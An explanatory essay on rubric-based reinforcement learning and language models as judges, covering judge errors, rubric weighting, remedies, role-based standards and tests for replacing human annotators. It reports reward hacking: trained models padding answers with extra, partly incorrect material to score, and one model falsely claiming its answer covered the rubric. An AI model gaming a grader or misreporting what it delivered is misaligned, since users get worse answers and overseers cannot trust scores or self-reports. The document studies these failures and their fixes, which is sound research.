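A model can over-optimize against a rubric in training, just as it can against a reward model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes, a judge that wrongly gives credit and a rubric that leaves out something important.

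To study the first, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria the judge had just begun to credit for which a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected the credit. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge.

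The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. For example, if a criterion required advice to check blood sugar before meals and at bedtime, a judge might accept a response that mentioned only meals, infer advice that the response never gave, or accept a general remark about monitoring.

The researchers also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They had the model in training write responses with the rubric provided, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same text without the rubric. The rubric makes a large difference at first, but the difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without being given them. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training.

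A better judge did not fix the second cause. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model with the one they had trained on medical questions using the stronger judge. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Its ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, changed as follows:

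| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% for being correct or for leaving something out. A rubric writer can easily list five facts that an answer about insulin should include, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement it might make. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material, and the trained model's responses grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were less lopsided, but 76% of their weight still rewarded including something.

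This evidence is limited because models did all the judging and the researchers ran each kind of training only once. They also didn't test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

Other teams have seen cruder tricks. In early experiments for the checklist paper, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response they were supposed to give. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when the requested explanation was missing. A comparable answer about inflation would give only the definition but end with "this covers the definition and the main causes." By one late stage of training, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the scores no longer distinguished between those responses.

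Several remedies appeared in 2026. In *OPD Before RL*, a stricter judge must quote the passage that meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, so the model can't keep training on the same list. *RubricArmor* is meant to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses the weakness in the insulin example, where easy points can make up for a serious failure, by grouping criteria so that a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. None of these remedies can penalize a fault that the rubric's writers didn't think of.

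### Standards for a role

Rubrics fit the argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) that people's preferences are the wrong target. The paper argues that an assistant should meet standards suited to its role, rather than satisfy as fully as possible the preferences of the person it serves, or the combined preferences of many people.

The woman with diabetes shows why the two can differ. She might prefer to hear that she can put off insulin for a year, and might give that answer a thumbs-up. A good doctor would take her fear seriously, explain what delay could do to her kidneys and eyes, and leave the decision to her. The doctor would care about her preferences, and perhaps suggest a pen with a very fine needle, but wouldn't be trying to maximize her approval.

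A chatbot can also change its users' preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through the interaction itself. If so, a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects what people want from one that has influenced what they want. The users who felt increasingly understood by a flattering chatbot over three weeks are a possible example. Whether a response meets a standard such as "points out serious risks" does not depend on how the user feels about it afterward.

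But someone must choose the standards and decide how much each one counts. In HealthBench, physicians working with OpenAI made these choices. The insulin example gives 6 points for addressing a fear of needles and takes away 8 for inventing information, but those numbers don't follow from any fact about diabetes. Another group of doctors could choose different numbers and reverse the order of two responses. If developers set the weights by asking people which responses they prefer, they would be collecting comparisons again.

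Professional training doesn't remove the disagreement either. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that developers rely on psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether responses are safe, but that these experts rarely agree.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards. This gives patients a say as well as doctors, but the negotiators will still need a rule for settling their disagreements. Majority voting can produce a cycle among standards, as it can among three explanations of inflation.

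The argument is strongest where a role already has standards that most people accept. Doctors largely agree that someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance, even if the patient would rather hear otherwise. The argument is much weaker for a general assistant, which may act as a tutor, an editor and a friend. No profession has worked out how blunt such an assistant should be about a poem. Even for a general assistant, a written rubric has one advantage over a ranking, because anyone can see the 6 points for needles and argue for a different number.

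### Replacing the annotators

Both HealthBench and rubric training depend on a model doing work that people used to do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide when that is justified:

1. At least three people judge the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. Researchers set one person aside and check, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees more with the others.
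3. They test statistically whether the model does well enough against that person, with an allowance for being cheaper.
4. They repeat this for each person. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of them.

The allowance is 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts. Suppose the expert matches the other annotators better on 23 of 100 items, the model matches them better on 15, and the two tie on the rest. The model is 8 points behind, which is within the allowance, so it can pass if there are enough items to rule out chance. A model that passes is good enough for the price, but it may still be worse than the person it replaces.

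Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten collections of human judgments. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of instructions. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, which is the task most similar to the comparisons used in RLHF. Results also varied within collections. In one, models assessed emotional support for LGBTQ+ teenagers on ten aspects. All of them passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four other aspects, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

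Those models are old, but results are still mixed. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) adapts the test to data in which different people judged different items. Models passed in about half of the cases it examined, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when annotators choose among fixed answers, a model gets a perfect result on the test by always giving the majority's answer, so even a minority of 12 out of 25 has no influence. They suggest a modified test for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account. The Infinity-Chat study found that model judges also tend to match people less well where people disagree, so passing the test on clear cases is weak evidence that a model can judge divisive ones.

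Models agree with each other much more than people do. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students and six language models choose between pairs of responses in Chinese. The students agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time, and the models about 90% to 96%. The students could call a tie, which probably lowered their agreement a little.

The models' higher agreement doesn't show that they are better judges, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train them on similar preferences or on each other's output. If errors were independent, 94% agreement would mean that each judge was right about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for 78% agreement.

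Graders can agree with each other without judging quality well. Two programs that always choose the longer summary would agree 100% of the time, but in the 2020 summary project that rule matched annotators' choices only a little better than chance. Adding more such programs to a panel would make its verdicts look more certain without improving them.

The same worry applies to HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded responses, including its own. HealthDay's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* reported a warning from Girish Nadkarni, who heads artificial intelligence and human health at Mount Sinai's medical school, that this "may hide errors shared by both model and grader". GPT-4.1 applies the criteria about as consistently as physicians do, but that doesn't show that the criteria identify the better answer. To learn that, researchers would have to check whether people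 who read the higher-scoring answer about insulin understood it and then used insulin safely.
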